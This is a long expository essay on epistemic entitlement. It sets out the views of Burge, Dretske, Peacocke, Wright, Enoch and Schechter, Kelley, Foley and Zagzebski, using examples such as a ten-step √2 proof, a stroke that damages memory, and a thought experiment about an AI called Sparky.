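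Burge also counts something as a reason only if its content could serve as a premise, and the content of a perception could not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares that content to a map, which can be accurate or inaccurate, but nobody can draw a conclusion from it as they can from a sentence. So when a small child sees a ball and believes that it is round, her belief typically rests on no reason. She can know that it is round before she can think about her own vision, let alone ask how reliable it is.

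This gives Burge an answer to Sextus, who asked what makes one starting point better than another. Good eyesight is a better starting point than wishful thinking or affirming the consequent because it is reliable and they are not. But this answer depends on facts about the thinker and her surroundings that she may be unable to check.

### A ten-step proof

Burge thinks that most of our inferences also rest on entitlement, at least until we become quite sophisticated. Someone who uses modus ponens need not have a reason for thinking it a good rule, which is just as well, given what happened to Achilles. Longer reasoning also depends on memory. Suppose a student works through this proof in her head:

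1. Suppose that √2 = a/b, where a and b are whole numbers with no common factor above 1.
2. Then a² = 2b².
3. So a² is even.
4. So a is even, because odd numbers have odd squares.
5. So a = 2c, for some whole number c.
6. So 4c² = 2b².
7. So b² = 2c².
8. So b² is even.
9. So b is even, for the same reason as before.
10. So a and b are both divisible by 2, which contradicts line 1. Therefore √2 is not a fraction.

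According to Burge, her deductive competence differs from her eyesight in one important way. Eyes could have evolved to be unreliable, but a competence defined by a valid deductive rule preserves truth by its nature, so the steps she takes by using it have warrant in any environment. (Induction is less clear. He suspects that our inductive habits are reliable only because they match patterns in our surroundings, but he doubts that anyone knows enough to be confident.)

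Suppose line 10 of a student's proof uses line 4, which she proved several steps earlier and is no longer thinking about. If she needed an extra premise, "I remember proving line 4, and my memory is reliable", her proof of a theorem about numbers would depend partly on a claim about her own psychology, and she would need evidence for that claim. She would also have to keep this premise in mind while using it, which seems to require another premise about her memory of that one.

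Burge (1993), in *Content Preservation*, denies that a reasoner needs evidence that her reasoning is reliable. He begins with Descartes's observation that we can know something that is not evident by a long deduction. Burge leaves aside whether such knowledge is certain, but he agrees that it is demonstrative and a priori, meaning that its warrant does not come from the senses.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* describes three kinds of memory that he later distinguished. Experiential memory is remembering something from one's own point of view, such as blowing out the candles at a birthday party. Substantive content memory is recalling a fact, such as that the United States repeatedly tried to assassinate Fidel Castro. Purely preservative memory only keeps a thought for later use, together with the thinker's attitude to it and her warrant for it. The student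 uses this third kind at line 10. If her memory kept the thought that a is even but not her warrant for it, she would have to prove line 4 again each time she used it, and nobody could reason over any length of time.

Preservative memory adds no warrant of its own. If the student reached line 4 through an error, remembering it accurately does not make her any more warranted in believing it.

Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, object that the reliability of memory is an empirical question. They mainly attack a parallel that Burge drew with testimony. Burge had argued that a belief based on someone's word can be warranted a priori, because hearing the words only makes the message available to us, much as a diagram can help someone see that a theorem is true. They test this comparison by supposing that the perception was a hallucination.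 Someone who learns that she hallucinated the diagram still has her warrant for Pythagoras' theorem, but if Ben learns that he hallucinated Mary telling him about a stop sign, he loses his warrant for believing that the sign is there.

The student is in the same position as Ben. If she learned that a drug had been scrambling her memory for the past ten minutes, she would have to start the proof again. This may be a reason not to call her conclusion purely a priori, but it does not show that she needed a premise about her memory. Burge's later view of testimony also separates whether a warrant is a priori from whether it depends on premises. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to regard the claim that testimony can give a priori warrant as a large mistake, because hearing the words contributes some empirical warrant. He still holds that Ben can be entitled to believe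 Mary without inferring anything from premises about his hearing or her honesty.

### Reflecting on one's own reasoning

The student may also stop and ask whether she was right about line 4. Burge calls this critical reasoning, meaning reasoning about one's beliefs and reasons as such. He argues that people are entitled to self-knowledge about their beliefs and reasons, partly because critical reasoning would be impossible without it.

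Burge has stressed since his earliest work on the subject that this kind of self-knowledge is not open to brute error. Someone with healthy eyes can misperceive things in odd lighting, but someone who is wrong about what she now believes must have misused her capacity for self-knowledge, or that capacity must have malfunctioned.

This entitlement covers the student's judgement that she believes a is even because a² is even, but it doesn't follow that she is entitled to judge that the step is sound. Burge also doesn't think reflection can uncover everything that goes into a person's thinking, since much of it is unconscious. But he holds that if a person can deliberate about a belief and fails to do so when it would bear on her warrant, her belief is defective, although a small child's belief formed in the same way would not be.

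### Dretske: what we cannot help believing

The American philosopher Fred Dretske agrees that entitlement needs no reasons, but does not require reliability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that two people with the same experiences, beliefs and ways of reasoning must have the same entitlements, whatever their surroundings.

Dretske grounds entitlement in the fact that some beliefs are immediate and irresistible. He writes, "We have a right to accept what we are powerless to reject". A person who looks at a lit screen immediately believes that there is a bright screen in front of her, and she can't help believing it. People are only obliged to do what they can do, so she can't be obliged to avoid this belief.

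Dretske does not think that being compelled to believe something always gives a person the right to believe it. Suppose a trustworthy friend has told her that the screen is only a well-made poster, and she ignores him and believes her eyes. By then she may be unable to help believing that it is a screen, but a responsible person would have heeded the warning and not formed the belief. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to avoid hitting a child at the last moment, but he is still at fault because he could have taken a taxi.

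Michael Williams objects that a right of this kind must bring duties. If another person's challenge can cancel an entitlement, the believer must be able to answer the challenge to get it back. Small children mostly cannot do that, so they might lose many of the entitlements the theory was meant to give them.

Burge's objection to equating warrant with blamelessness also applies here. People can blamelessly hold superstitions and follow bad inductive habits. Burge also thinks that questions of blame and responsibility don't arise when a person has no control over forming a belief, so blame and responsibility can't explain why the belief has warrant. Dretske treats the same lack of control as the source of the right to hold the belief.

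Dretske's account also suits perception better than reasoning. If someone found affirming the consequent irresistible, Dretske would have to explain how a responsible person could have avoided it. The student's inference, on the other hand, is a good one even though she could easily have paused at line 4 and withheld judgement.

### Peacocke: explaining why a step leads to truth

The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke agrees with Burge that entitlement requires a tendency towards truth, but he also requires a particular kind of explanation for that tendency. In *The Realm of Reason* (2004), which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, he applies entitlement both to beliefs and to the transitions by which people reach them. He also uses the term for inferences, so he doesn't separate entitlement from justification as Burge does.

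In a hypothetical case, a psychological quirk makes a man judge that the St. Louis Cardinals have won whenever he sees a cardinal fly overhead. By coincidence, he sees cardinals only on days when the team wins, so his judgements are nearly always true, but they are not rational. Peacocke's explanation is that a rational transition leads to truth because of the nature and content of the mental states involved, and nothing about seeing a bird explains the baseball results.

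For perception, Peacocke starts with simple experiences, such as when something looks round. When perception is working properly, the thing's roundness causes the experience. An experience in which someone looks like a soldier is different, since it also depends on knowing how soldiers dress. Peacocke then uses the principle that a good explanation reduces complexity to argue that simple experiences are mostly correct.

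Peacocke's example is the six-fold symmetry of snowflakes. It looks improbable until one learns that the oxygen molecules in ice are roughly spherical and that packing spheres on a plane with the least energy produces hexagons. Supposing that each flake grows on a six-armed skeleton would not help, because its symmetry would need explaining too. He thinks that natural selection of perceptual systems that represent the world correctly best explains why experiences that represent the world exist. A deceiving demon would need a mind at least as complex as ours, and a randomly generated universe of deluded brains would need very complicated initial conditions.

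Peacocke needs this argument to be a priori. Ralph Wedgwood objects that, if it is, Darwin could have found out just by thinking about his own experiences that he evolved by natural selection. Burge denies that reflection on the nature of perception can show it to be reliable. Evolution favours what helps animals survive long enough to reproduce, and a quick alarm that is often false can be more useful than a slow, accurate one. Human vision is close to optimal at several tasks, but people had to discover this by experiment. Burge and Peacocke are closer on deduction, since Burge also explains the reliability of a valid inference by the nature of the competence behind it.

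Peacocke also requires a transition to be rational from the thinker's own point of view, which means she must appreciate that her grounds are good enough. Miguel Fernández points out that if appreciating this means judging it to be so, she must also appreciate her grounds for that judgement, and so on without end. Burge avoids this regress because he has no such requirement.

### Does the thinker first need warrant for trusting the faculty?

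Wright and Burge both hold that some warrant needs no evidence. Wright's entitlements are to presuppositions such as "my eyes are working", while Burge's are to ordinary beliefs such as "that ball is red".

For Wright, an experience supports an ordinary belief only if the thinker already has warrant for the presupposition. In his analogy, seeing someone kick a ball into a net is evidence of a goal only for a spectator who already has warrant for thinking that a match is in progress. Burge denies that a perceptual belief needs any such prior warrant. So at line 10, the student needs warrant for the claim that her memory is working on Wright's view, whereas on Burge's view her memory needs to be working.

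They agree that she would lose her warrant if she had good reason to think her memory was faulty. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin Davies replies that it doesn't follow that she needed prior warrant for thinking her memory sound. She may instead be entitled not to doubt it.

Burge adds that a background warrant cannot support a belief unless it is operative in the thinker's mind, which would require the thinker to have some actual attitude to the presupposition. He thinks most people have no such attitude, so few of them would have warranted perceptual beliefs if it were required. Wright's later view, that a child needs no explicit trust in her eyes, is partly an answer to this kind of worry. But Wright still has to explain how warrant for a proposition she has never considered can support what she believes.

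### Two thinkers who cannot tell themselves apart

Suppose Anna and Beth each work through the proof in their heads, and their conscious thoughts match exactly. At line 10, both seem to remember having shown that a is even. Anna's memory is normal. Beth had a small stroke overnight, and her memory now supplies plausible lines whether or not she has proved them. This time it happened to supply the right one. Neither has any reason to suspect that something is wrong.

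On Burge's view, Anna is entitled to rely on line 4 at this point but Beth is not, because a malfunction produced Beth's apparent memory. He thinks Beth would lack entitlement even if the malfunction reliably produced true beliefs. The same applies if an outside intrusion replaces the person's own competence. The case of intrusion matters later for people who suspect that an AI system has shaped their thinking. Dretske would have to treat the two women alike, since they have the same inner life and feel the same compulsion. Both also meet Wright's conditions for trusting their memories.

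Burge thinks a person can be entitled to false beliefs. Suppose that Beth had no stroke, but that scientists secretly put her healthy brain in a vat and connected it to a computer that feeds her illusions. Almost all her new perceptual beliefs are false, but Burge says she is still entitled to them, because her perceptual system is working properly and is reliable in the kind of environment that gave her perceptions their content. Even someone born in a vat can have such entitlements, for example if the scientists copied her stimuli from an ordinary environment. But a brain whose history had no connection to the things we perceive could not share our beliefs about them.

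So the woman in the vat can be entitled to her perceptual beliefs even though almost all of them are false, while the woman with the stroke may not be entitled to a true line of a proof that she remembers. Burge can explain this by saying that the first woman's surroundings are at fault, whereas the second woman's own faculties are. But many philosophers want to credit the woman in the vat because she is doing as well as anyone could in her position, and that is equally true of the woman with the stroke. Burge would say that this makes both women responsible or blameless.

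### The missing guidance

Suppose that Anna and Beth both wonder whether to trust their memories. On Burge's theory, each is entitled to trust her memory if it is working, but whether it is working is what she wanted to find out.

According to Burge, a woman looking at something red can reason that her belief that it is red has warrant, that any warranted perceptual belief comes from a reliable and well-functioning process, and that her belief therefore does too. He thinks this reasoning is sound for someone whose eyes work. Someone with damaged eyes could blamelessly reason the same way and be wrong at the first step, perhaps without being able to tell. Burge does not offer the argument as an answer to anyone's doubts.

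Laurence BonJour used a similar case to argue that reliability without reasons is not enough for warrant. He imagined a clairvoyant whose power is reliable but who has no grounds for thinking so. BonJour concluded that her beliefs are unwarranted because, from her own point of view, their truth seems to be an accident. Burge replies that we judge her harshly because we know clairvoyance is not a real ability. If it were a natural sense with a proper causal mechanism, and she had no reason to doubt it, she would be in the same position as a child who believes what she sees. Burge says a standard can apply to a person's point of view even if she cannot apply it from that point of view herself.

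Other philosophers object that epistemology should help people decide what to believe. Burge answers that not every standard has to tell people what to do. Nobody can follow advice about how to form her first perceptual beliefs, and a person with defective faculties could follow excellent advice and still lack knowledge. He does think other norms should guide the thinking people can control.

His more general reply is that someone can have warrant without being able to show that they have it. Anna knows that √2 is not a fraction even if she can't prove that her memory works. If knowledge required such a proof, small children would know nothing, and Alston's regress would begin again. This is a good answer to the objection that Anna lacks warrant because she can't demonstrate it, but it doesn't help her decide whether to trust herself, because Beth could say the same thing.

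Guidance also matters more for reasoning than for eyesight. People form perceptual beliefs too quickly to steer them, but Anna and Beth can stop and check their reasoning. Burge's list of ways to get evidence of one's own reliability includes finding out whether one is ill, looking for independent signs that one's beliefs are true, and studying how the faculty works. Beth could write the ten lines down and compare them with what she seems to remember, or see a doctor. Either check would give her reasons, and so justification, but each relies on some other faculty that the stroke has not damaged. If she doubts all her reasoning at once, she has no such faculty to turn to, and she cannot settle the matter by appealing to an entitlement she might not have.

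## Enoch and Schechter: methods we cannot do without

On Burge's view, whether Beth may trust her memory depends on whether it is working, which she cannot tell. Enoch and Schechter ask what she would have to give up if she stopped trusting it. They argue that rational people have to pursue certain projects, such as explaining the world around them, and that a person is entitled to use a basic method if one of these projects cannot succeed unless the method works. They call such methods "justified", but this is a kind of entitlement, because the thinker needs no reasons for using them. Schechter later called it entitlement in *Internalism and Entitlement to Rules and Methods*.

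### The blind man's path

The idea comes from Hans Reichenbach, whose defence of induction also inspired Wright's strategic entitlement. In 1949, Reichenbach imagined a blind man lost in the mountains who feels a trail with his stick. He does not know where it goes, and it may take him over a precipice. He follows it anyway, because if he can get out at all, it will be by this trail.

The blind man has no evidence that the trail leads to safety, so he is not justified in believing that it does. But he is right to follow it, and we would criticise him if he sat down and waited to freeze. A responsible person usually wants some evidence that a method works before she stakes her life on it. The blind man can be responsible without such evidence because, if the trail does not lead to safety, he would have been lost whatever he did.

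Reichenbach thought that reasoning of this kind gave people only a practical justification for using induction. He also thought there were no facts about which projects people ought to pursue, so on his view nobody is obliged to make predictions. Enoch and Schechter think there are such facts, and their account depends on this.

### The two conditions

Enoch and Schechter think four projects are rationally required: explaining the world, deliberating about what to do, planning for the future, and evaluating one's own patterns of thinking. Someone who never tried to make sense of what was happening around her would be doing something wrong, whatever her goals were, though Enoch and Schechter don't mean that everyone should be an amateur scientist.

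If a project is optional, a person with only one doubtful way of pursuing it has a choice. She can use the doubtful method or drop the project. She can't rationally drop a required project, so she has to use the method. On this account, a thinker is entitled to use a method as basic, in the absence of defeaters, if some project is rationally required for her and two conditions hold:

- **Success condition:** she can succeed in the project by using the method.
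- **Last-hope condition:** she cannot succeed in the project if the method is ineffective.

A method is ineffective for a person if she cannot succeed by using it. So the last-hope condition allows that other methods might work too. It requires only that if any method would work for her, this one would. A person succeeds in explaining the world if her explanations are good enough to make the project worth pursuing, even if they are imperfect.

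What a thinker "can" do depends on her actual abilities, in circumstances not too different from her own. In some remote possible world, mystical contemplation may make everything instantly intelligible. Enoch and Schechter think this is irrelevant to us, just as it is irrelevant to the blind man that, in some possible world, an eagle would rescue him if he jumped up and down three times.

### A wet kitchen floor

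Suppose a woman finds water on her kitchen floor. The window is shut and the pipe under the sink is dripping, so she concludes that the pipe has leaked. She has used inference to the best explanation, and the account says she was entitled to use it:

1. She is rationally required to try to make sense of the world around her.
2. She can do this reasonably well by believing the best explanations of what she observes.
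3. If this method were ineffective, similar methods would presumably be ineffective too, and she has no very different method that would work.
4. So she is entitled to infer to the best explanation, and her belief about the pipe has warrant unless something defeats it.

Enoch and Schechter defend modus ponens by appealing to plans for contingencies. Someone who plans to call a plumber if a leak gets worse can carry out the plan only by noticing that the leak has got worse and concluding that it is time to call. If modus ponens were unreliable, this kind of planning would systematically fail.

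She has no such need for affirming the consequent. That rule would have her infer "the leak has got worse" from "if the leak gets worse, I will call the plumber" and "I am calling the plumber", although she may be calling about the boiler. She can make and carry out plans even though this rule is useless, so it fails the last-hope condition. Wishful thinking fails both conditions, because she won't find out why the floor is wet by believing in whichever cause would be cheapest to repair, and she can find out by other means.

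Reichenbach's defence of induction was well known to support infinitely many rival inductive rules equally well. Enoch and Schechter accept a mild form of this result. On their account, someone who ranked explanations slightly differently from us would be entitled to do so, since her method would probably work if ours did. They think this is harmless as long as the account doesn't entitle anyone to use a crazy rule.

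Enoch and Schechter's hardest test is a community that reasons by counter-induction. The more often its members have seen something happen, the less they expect it to happen again. Suppose they are so attached to this rule that they have no other way to make predictions if it fails. They meet the last-hope condition but not the success condition, because counter-induction won't give them good predictions. Enoch and Schechter say these people are very unlucky, since they can't succeed whatever they do. Enoch and Schechter also conjecture, without proof, that no rule is both good enough to meet the success condition and too crazy to be justified.

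### Why no belief about reliability comes first

Neither condition requires the woman to believe anything about inference to the best explanation. The Tortoise's regress is one reason not to require this, and Schechter adds another. Suppose every justified method is justified because of a justified belief that it is reliable, and every justified belief is justified because a justified method produced it. Then each justification depends on another, and nothing explains why any method or belief is justified. Schechter thinks the requirement looks plausible only because we generalise from derived methods, such as reading a thermometer, to basic ones.

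Dropping the requirement also allows some circular arguments to be useful. One such argument is that inference to the best explanation is reliable, because science has been very successful using it and that success would otherwise be a mystery. This argument is itself an inference to the best explanation. Enoch and Schechter think a person may still use it, because she was entitled to the method before she had the argument. An astrologer who defends astrology by consulting the stars had no such entitlement. If the two conditions are right, they distinguish these two cases, which Alston's circular track records could not do.

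But a thinker can't always tell whether she meets the conditions. The blind man knows only that the trail may lead to safety. Enoch and Schechter considered interpreting "can succeed" as "may succeed, for all the thinker knows", but they rejected this because it would explain justification in terms of what a person knows or justifiably believes. Their success condition concerns what the thinker is actually able to do. So if a demon is deceiving someone whose thoughts match ours exactly, she may not be entitled to infer to the best explanation even though we are. They point out that she needs to be able to succeed only in circumstances close enough to hers, but they admit that the result is counterintuitive and accept it.

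So Beth can work out that she has no substitute for memory, but not that her own memory is still good enough. In this respect, she is no better off than on Burge's view.

### Bribes, chocolate and a quirky goddess

If someone offers a woman a large sum of money to believe that it will rain tomorrow, she has a practical reason to believe it but no more evidence of rain than before. Enoch and Schechter use a bribe of this kind to distinguish practical from epistemic justification. Their critics think a method's indispensability also gives us only a practical reason to rely on it.

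Jenkins (2007), in *Entitlement and rationality*, makes this objection to Wright, with chocolate in place of money. Wright says it is rational to trust one's senses because important projects depend on it. Jenkins replies that if he means practically rational, this doesn't answer the sceptic. The thought that a demon might be deceiving us was supposed to make us doubt that trusting our senses is *epistemically* rational. It doesn't make it any less sensible, in practice, to trust them and hope for the best.

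Having to trust a method does not by itself excuse a thinker for trusting it, because she has to trust it only if she pursues the project. Jenkins compares this to killing someone because it is the only way to get a job. The killer has no excuse, since he could have gone without the job. He might have one if he were morally obliged to take the job, and similarly the thinker might have one if she were epistemically obliged to pursue the project.

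Jenkins thinks this leads to a dilemma. If epistemic obligations can be impossible to fulfil, we may be obliged to pursue a project that we have no rational way of pursuing. If they are always possible to fulfil, anyone who says that we are obliged to pursue the project *rationally* already assumes that we can rationally trust its presuppositions, which is what they set out to show.

This is also a problem for Enoch and Schechter, who appeal to projects that people are required to pursue. They can avoid assuming what they want to prove by saying only that people must try to explain the world, without also requiring rational trust. But then they need a further reason to think that needing a method makes the resulting beliefs reasonable.

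Jenkins also considers whether it helps to count only intellectual benefits. Suppose a goddess promises a woman that if she believes one falsehood, all her other thinking will go brilliantly for the rest of her life. The reward is purely intellectual, but the belief is still irrational.

Jenkins compares accepting a proposition to filling in a crossword answer. If a goddess offers to help with every other clue in return for a wrong answer at 5 across, writing it in may get more of the puzzle right, but it is bad solving, because the point of filling in 5 across is to get that answer right. Similarly, Jenkins argues, someone who accepts a proposition aims to accept something that is probably true, given their situation. Wright has shown at most that trusting our senses helps us find out other things, so he has not shown that the trust is epistemically rational.

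### Replies on Wright's behalf

Wright (2014) requires that a real entitlement not compromise any legitimate standard of inquiry, and this condition distinguishes trust in our senses from the goddess's bargain. Someone can refuse the bargain and go on following her evidence, but if she refused to trust any of her faculties, she would have no evidence to follow. So Wright can explain why indispensability is different from a reward. But he still gives no reason to think our senses are reliable, and he needs one if Jenkins is right about the aim of acceptance.

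Nikolaj Pedersen looks for the answer in the value of true belief. The simplest version is that trusting a cornerstone can only help us gain true beliefs. Jenkins doubts this, because someone who trusts a false cornerstone has at least one more false belief and probably many, and notes that Pedersen has raised a similar problem. Pedersen also gives up the version that compares expected gains and losses. He proposes instead that true belief is valuable, and that an attitude can get some value from aiming at true belief even if it fails to achieve it.

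This reply makes the value of trust intellectual, so it is better than pointing to chocolate or survival. But a person who believes in ectoplasm may also be aiming at the truth. If that is enough to make trust valuable, her trust is as valuable as ours.

Hamid Vahid agrees that Wright's arguments look practical, but thinks they can still bear on whether cornerstones have warrant. Some philosophers hold that how much evidence a person needs to know something depends on what is at stake for her. Vahid extends this to intellectual stakes, and concludes that cornerstones may have enough evidence. This would preserve the warrant but contradict Wright's claim that it doesn't come from evidence. It also requires that there be some evidence for cornerstones, since stakes can affect only how much is enough.

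### Is indispensability different from a bribe?

Enoch and Schechter have two main replies to the charge that their account is merely practical. One is that they are explaining why a method is justified, not giving the thinker a reason to use it. The woman in the kitchen bases her belief that the pipe has leaked on the water and the dripping, not on her need to explain things, and she may never have thought about whether she has that need.

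They also reply that a method can be useful without being indispensable, and that people can value a project without being required to pursue it. To test this, they imagine someone threatening to make a person misperceive everything unless she uses an otherwise unjustified method, such as reading tea leaves. If she adopts the method because of the threat, she uses other reasoning to choose it, so it isn't basic for her.

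Suppose she was already using tea leaves as a basic method before the threat. If she keeps using them, she may explain the world successfully, but only because the threat is not carried out. The tea leaves themselves explain nothing, so they fail the success condition. They also fail the last-hope condition, because she can still explain things in the ordinary way, even if someone is threatening to interfere.

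In a harder case, mystical contemplation would give someone true explanations, and a jealous god would ruin her attempts to use any other method. If the god supplies the explanations, she hasn't succeeded by her own method, but if contemplation works more like a sense, perhaps she is justified in relying on it. Enoch and Schechter say that if a critic could construct a case where neither answer applies, they would accept that the strange method is justified.

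These replies deal well with bribes and threats, but they don't settle what kind of merit a method has when it passes the test. Enoch and Schechter say that a person who uses such a method is epistemically *responsible*. Schechter distinguishes this from being blameless. Someone who makes a trivial mistake in reasoning because she is distracted by something important may be blameless, but her belief is still unjustified. So he claims more than Dretske, who thought we have a right to beliefs we can't help forming.

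Enoch and Schechter also deny that their account makes truth irrelevant, since nobody counts as a successful explainer if her beliefs are wildly wrong. This is their best answer to Jenkins, because the success condition then rules out methods that could never lead a person to the truth. But a method can meet this condition and still be misleading her now, because the condition requires only that she could succeed with it in circumstances close to her own.

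### Hallie, Sally and Sparky

Enoch later applied the account to ethics. When a woman deliberates about taking a job, she assumes that one option makes the most sense for her, and that her choosing it is not what makes this true. Enoch argues that deliberation is a required project and depends on this assumption. He concludes that we have some epistemic justification for believing in objective facts about what we ought to do, even if those facts explain nothing that scientists observe.

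In *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, McPherson and Plunkett object that even an overwhelming need for a belief is no evidence that the belief is true. They imagine Hallie, who believes that she sounds exactly like Steve Perry of the band Journey when she sings in the shower. She could tell that she doesn't if she listened. Then a demon threatens to torture every sentient being if she gives up this belief. She now has an excellent moral reason to keep it, but no epistemic justification for it.

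They explain this with a constraint they call Truth-Directedness. Any explanation of why a basic source of belief provides epistemic justification must appeal, at least in part, to some positive connection between that source and the truth. They leave open what the connection is. It could be that the source is reliable, or that responsible people looking for the truth would use it.

But the connection has to be part of the explanation of why a method is justified. Suppose someone says that basic methods are justified because God commands us to use them. Even if God commands only reliable methods, this theory violates the constraint, because it explains their justification by the command and not by their reliability. McPherson and Plunkett think Enoch's theory violates it in the same way, because it explains a method's justification by our need for the method.

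Their main counterexample compares a woman called Sally with Sparky, an artificial intelligence that has beliefs but cannot deliberate about what to do. Sparky has received input from Sally's senses all her life. It remembers and reasons exactly as she does, and it has reached the same moral beliefs on the same grounds. Since only Sally has the project of deliberating, Enoch's theory gives her, but not Sparky, some justification for believing in moral facts. But it is hard to see how being able to deliberate could make her belief better supported.

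In another case, a demon switches off a man's capacity to deliberate for a while without his noticing. On a straightforward reading of Enoch, the man has less justification for believing in moral facts during that time.

Enoch and Schechter's original account does better against this objection than the version McPherson and Plunkett criticise, whose only condition is that treating a method as basic is indispensable to a required project. The original account's success condition gives truth a role in the explanation, at least for projects that can't succeed without true beliefs. Enoch and Schechter think deliberation is one of these, since there is little value in doing what seems best if that has no connection with what is best. But whether people can succeed in deliberation in this sense depends on whether their moral judgements are ever a guide to moral facts, which Enoch's opponents dispute.

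The success condition does not distinguish Sparky from Sally, because their methods are equally closely connected to the truth. Enoch and Schechter could reply that their conditions are sufficient and perhaps not necessary, so Sparky may be justified on other grounds. But Sally has those grounds too, so it is unclear what her need to deliberate adds to her justification.

### Kelley: only what inquiry requires

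One response to the worry that practical needs have nothing to do with truth is to count only the projects that finding the truth requires. Enoch and Schechter considered restricting their account to purely intellectual projects but decided against it. They thought the restricted account would explain less and would leave out methods such as moral intuition, which people need to decide what to do. They also doubted that anyone could separate purely intellectual goals from other goals.

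Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification* ("zetetic" means "concerned with inquiry"), adopts the restriction and argues that deciding what to do is itself part of inquiry. Someone who wants to know where to buy lion's mane mushrooms near her home has to decide whether to try the farmers' market, how to get there, and what to do if an accident blocks the road. Even a chess player who stares at the ceiling while she thinks has to decide which moves to examine.

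According to Kelley, a method is a basic source of justification if it is indispensable to a project that is part of being a successful inquirer, for creatures like us. A successful inquirer is someone whose inquiries reach the truth often enough. Deliberation counts as such a project because many important inquiries include it and would probably fail without it. Sleep doesn't, because although people need it to inquire, it is not part of inquiring.

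Kelley's version agrees with the common view that someone deceived by a demon is as justified as we are. On this version, justification depends on which methods a successful inquirer with similar capacities would need, and the victim uses those methods. But the restriction doesn't obviously remove the difference between Sally and Sparky. Sparky benefits from Sally's decisions about where to look, so it can inquire successfully without deliberating. Methods that are indispensable only to deliberation are therefore not indispensable to Sparky.

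This version meets Truth-Directedness, but Kelley thinks that is too easy. A theory that required basic methods to be *unreliable* would also mention a connection with truth. So Kelley adds that the connection must give some reason to think the method reliable, and argues that indispensability to inquiry does:

1. If a method that inquiry depends on were unreliable, people would normally notice and stop relying on it, so there would be few successful inquirers.
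2. There are many successful inquirers.
3. So methods that inquiry depends on are normally reliable.

This is the most direct answer to the charge that usefulness is no sign of truth, because the inference runs from people's need for a method to its reliability. Kelley does not claim the inference is certain. People may have no way of finding out that a method is unreliable, and the most basic methods are the hardest to check. Kelley also acknowledges that an unreliable method could count as justified if a person's other inquiries would collapse without it. That is close to the goddess's bargain, in which a person accepts one falsehood for the sake of many truths. Kelley sets the problem aside because most contemporary epistemology faces similar trade-offs.

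The argument also depends on its second premise, that there are many successful inquirers. Kelley says that most people would agree with this, and leaves radical scepticism aside. But we know how well people's inquiries have gone only by remembering them, observing the results and inferring what explains them. A thinker who already trusts these methods can use Kelley's argument to explain why they deserve her trust, but she can't establish the premise if she doubts all of them at once.

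## Foley and Zagzebski: self-trust and trust in others

Kelley's argument helps only someone who already trusts her own faculties. The American philosopher Richard Foley thinks everyone has this trust, because nobody could live anything like a normal life without it. Since no proof can replace this trust, he asks how much of it is reasonable and what might undermine it.

Foley uses *self-trust* to cover both a person's trust in her faculties and her trust in the opinions she forms with them. He thinks trust in one tends to transfer to the other. Someone who trusts her memory will mostly trust what she remembers, and someone who is confident of what she remembers will think well of her memory.

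### Surviving one's own criticism

Foley considers a person who wants accurate and comprehensive beliefs, and asks what would leave her with nothing to criticise in herself. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Irrationality and Intellectual Flaws*, he requires opinions and methods "capable of withstanding one's own, most severe critical scrutiny". Being satisfied with them now isn't enough. If a woman is sure that she can drive to work in twenty minutes, but would remember on reflection that she has been late every day this month, her opinion fails Foley's test even if nobody ever challenges it.

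A brain in a vat could pass the test, because its opinions might fit together perfectly and include a convincing account of why its senses are reliable. Reflection would then never reveal a problem. Foley accepts that a thinker can be rational in his sense and still be wrong about almost everything. Burge would call such a thinker responsible, but he denies that responsibility is the same as warrant.

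Foley also has to explain why a person may use her faculties before she has examined them. In *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, Fricker (2014) finds his discussion thin and supplies an argument for him. Nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, and forming beliefs without using one's faculties is impossible, so nobody who is to have beliefs is obliged to stop using them. Fricker accepts this argument but points out that it makes using our faculties permissible only in the weak sense that it isn't forbidden. She also thinks Foley is too optimistic about where reflection will lead. He discusses experiments in which people make systematic errors in reasoning and concludes that at worst we must learn to do better.

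Linda Zagzebski, another American philosopher, gives a fuller account of why self-trust is rational in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth* (2013). She starts from the desire to find out how the world is, which she thinks virtually everybody has. People can check one faculty against another, and many of their beliefs fail these checks. But they can't check all their faculties at once from the outside. A person with self-trust has the confidence in her faculties that she would have if she could check them all this way. She assumes they are generally reliable and relies on them.

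Zagzebski thinks that being rational means doing better what people already do, which includes resolving conflicts among their own mental states. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, Zagzebski (2017) gives the example of someone who seems to remember turning off the sprinklers, hears them come on, and gives up the memory. A reflective person faces another conflict when she learns that no faculty can be checked independently, because she wants full support for her beliefs and can't have it. Zagzebski thinks this person should go on trusting her faculties, now aware that she is doing so.

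But some ways of removing a conflict are bad. Zagzebski's reviewers put to her the case of a father who can't bear to believe that his son has died in a war, and so might dismiss every report of the death. Zagzebski replies that he is trying to keep a belief whether or not it is true, so he isn't being *conscientious*, which means using one's faculties as well as one can to get the truth.

Pritchard and Ryan (2014), in *Zagzebski on Rationality*, object that Zagzebski's account is especially vulnerable to scepticism. People naturally look for reasons for their beliefs, and a sceptic could claim to be doing this more thoroughly than anyone else. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, agrees that this is what makes scepticism worrying and says she has no solution to it. She claims only that trust is the most rational response.

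### From oneself to other people

Foley describes three attitudes to what other people think. An *egotist* never takes anybody's word for anything. An *egoist* does so only when she has evidence that the other person is reliable on the subject. A *universalist* treats anyone's belief as a reason to believe the same thing, unless she has a reason not to. Foley and Zagzebski both argue that self-trust leads to some form of universalism:

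1. I trust my own faculties, although I have no independent proof that they are reliable.
2. By using them, I learn that other people have similar faculties.
3. I have no reason to think that mine are generally better than theirs.
4. Consistency requires me to treat similar cases alike.
5. So I must give other people's beliefs some trust too, unless I have a reason not to.

Fricker attributes the same kind of argument to Keith Lehrer's *Self-Trust* (1997). Lehrer himself starts from the claim that I am worthy of my trust in what I accept. If I accept this claim, it applies to itself and so helps to support my accepting it. Lehrer openly acknowledges that this reasoning is circular.

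Foley adds that most of our beliefs come from other people, so we could hardly be reliable if they weren't. Zagzebski doubts this. Suppose a woman got 90 per cent of her beliefs from her teachers, and nearly all of those beliefs are true. Her teachers may still have been wrong about most things if they passed on only the best of what they believed. Zagzebski thinks premise 2 is a better basis for the argument.

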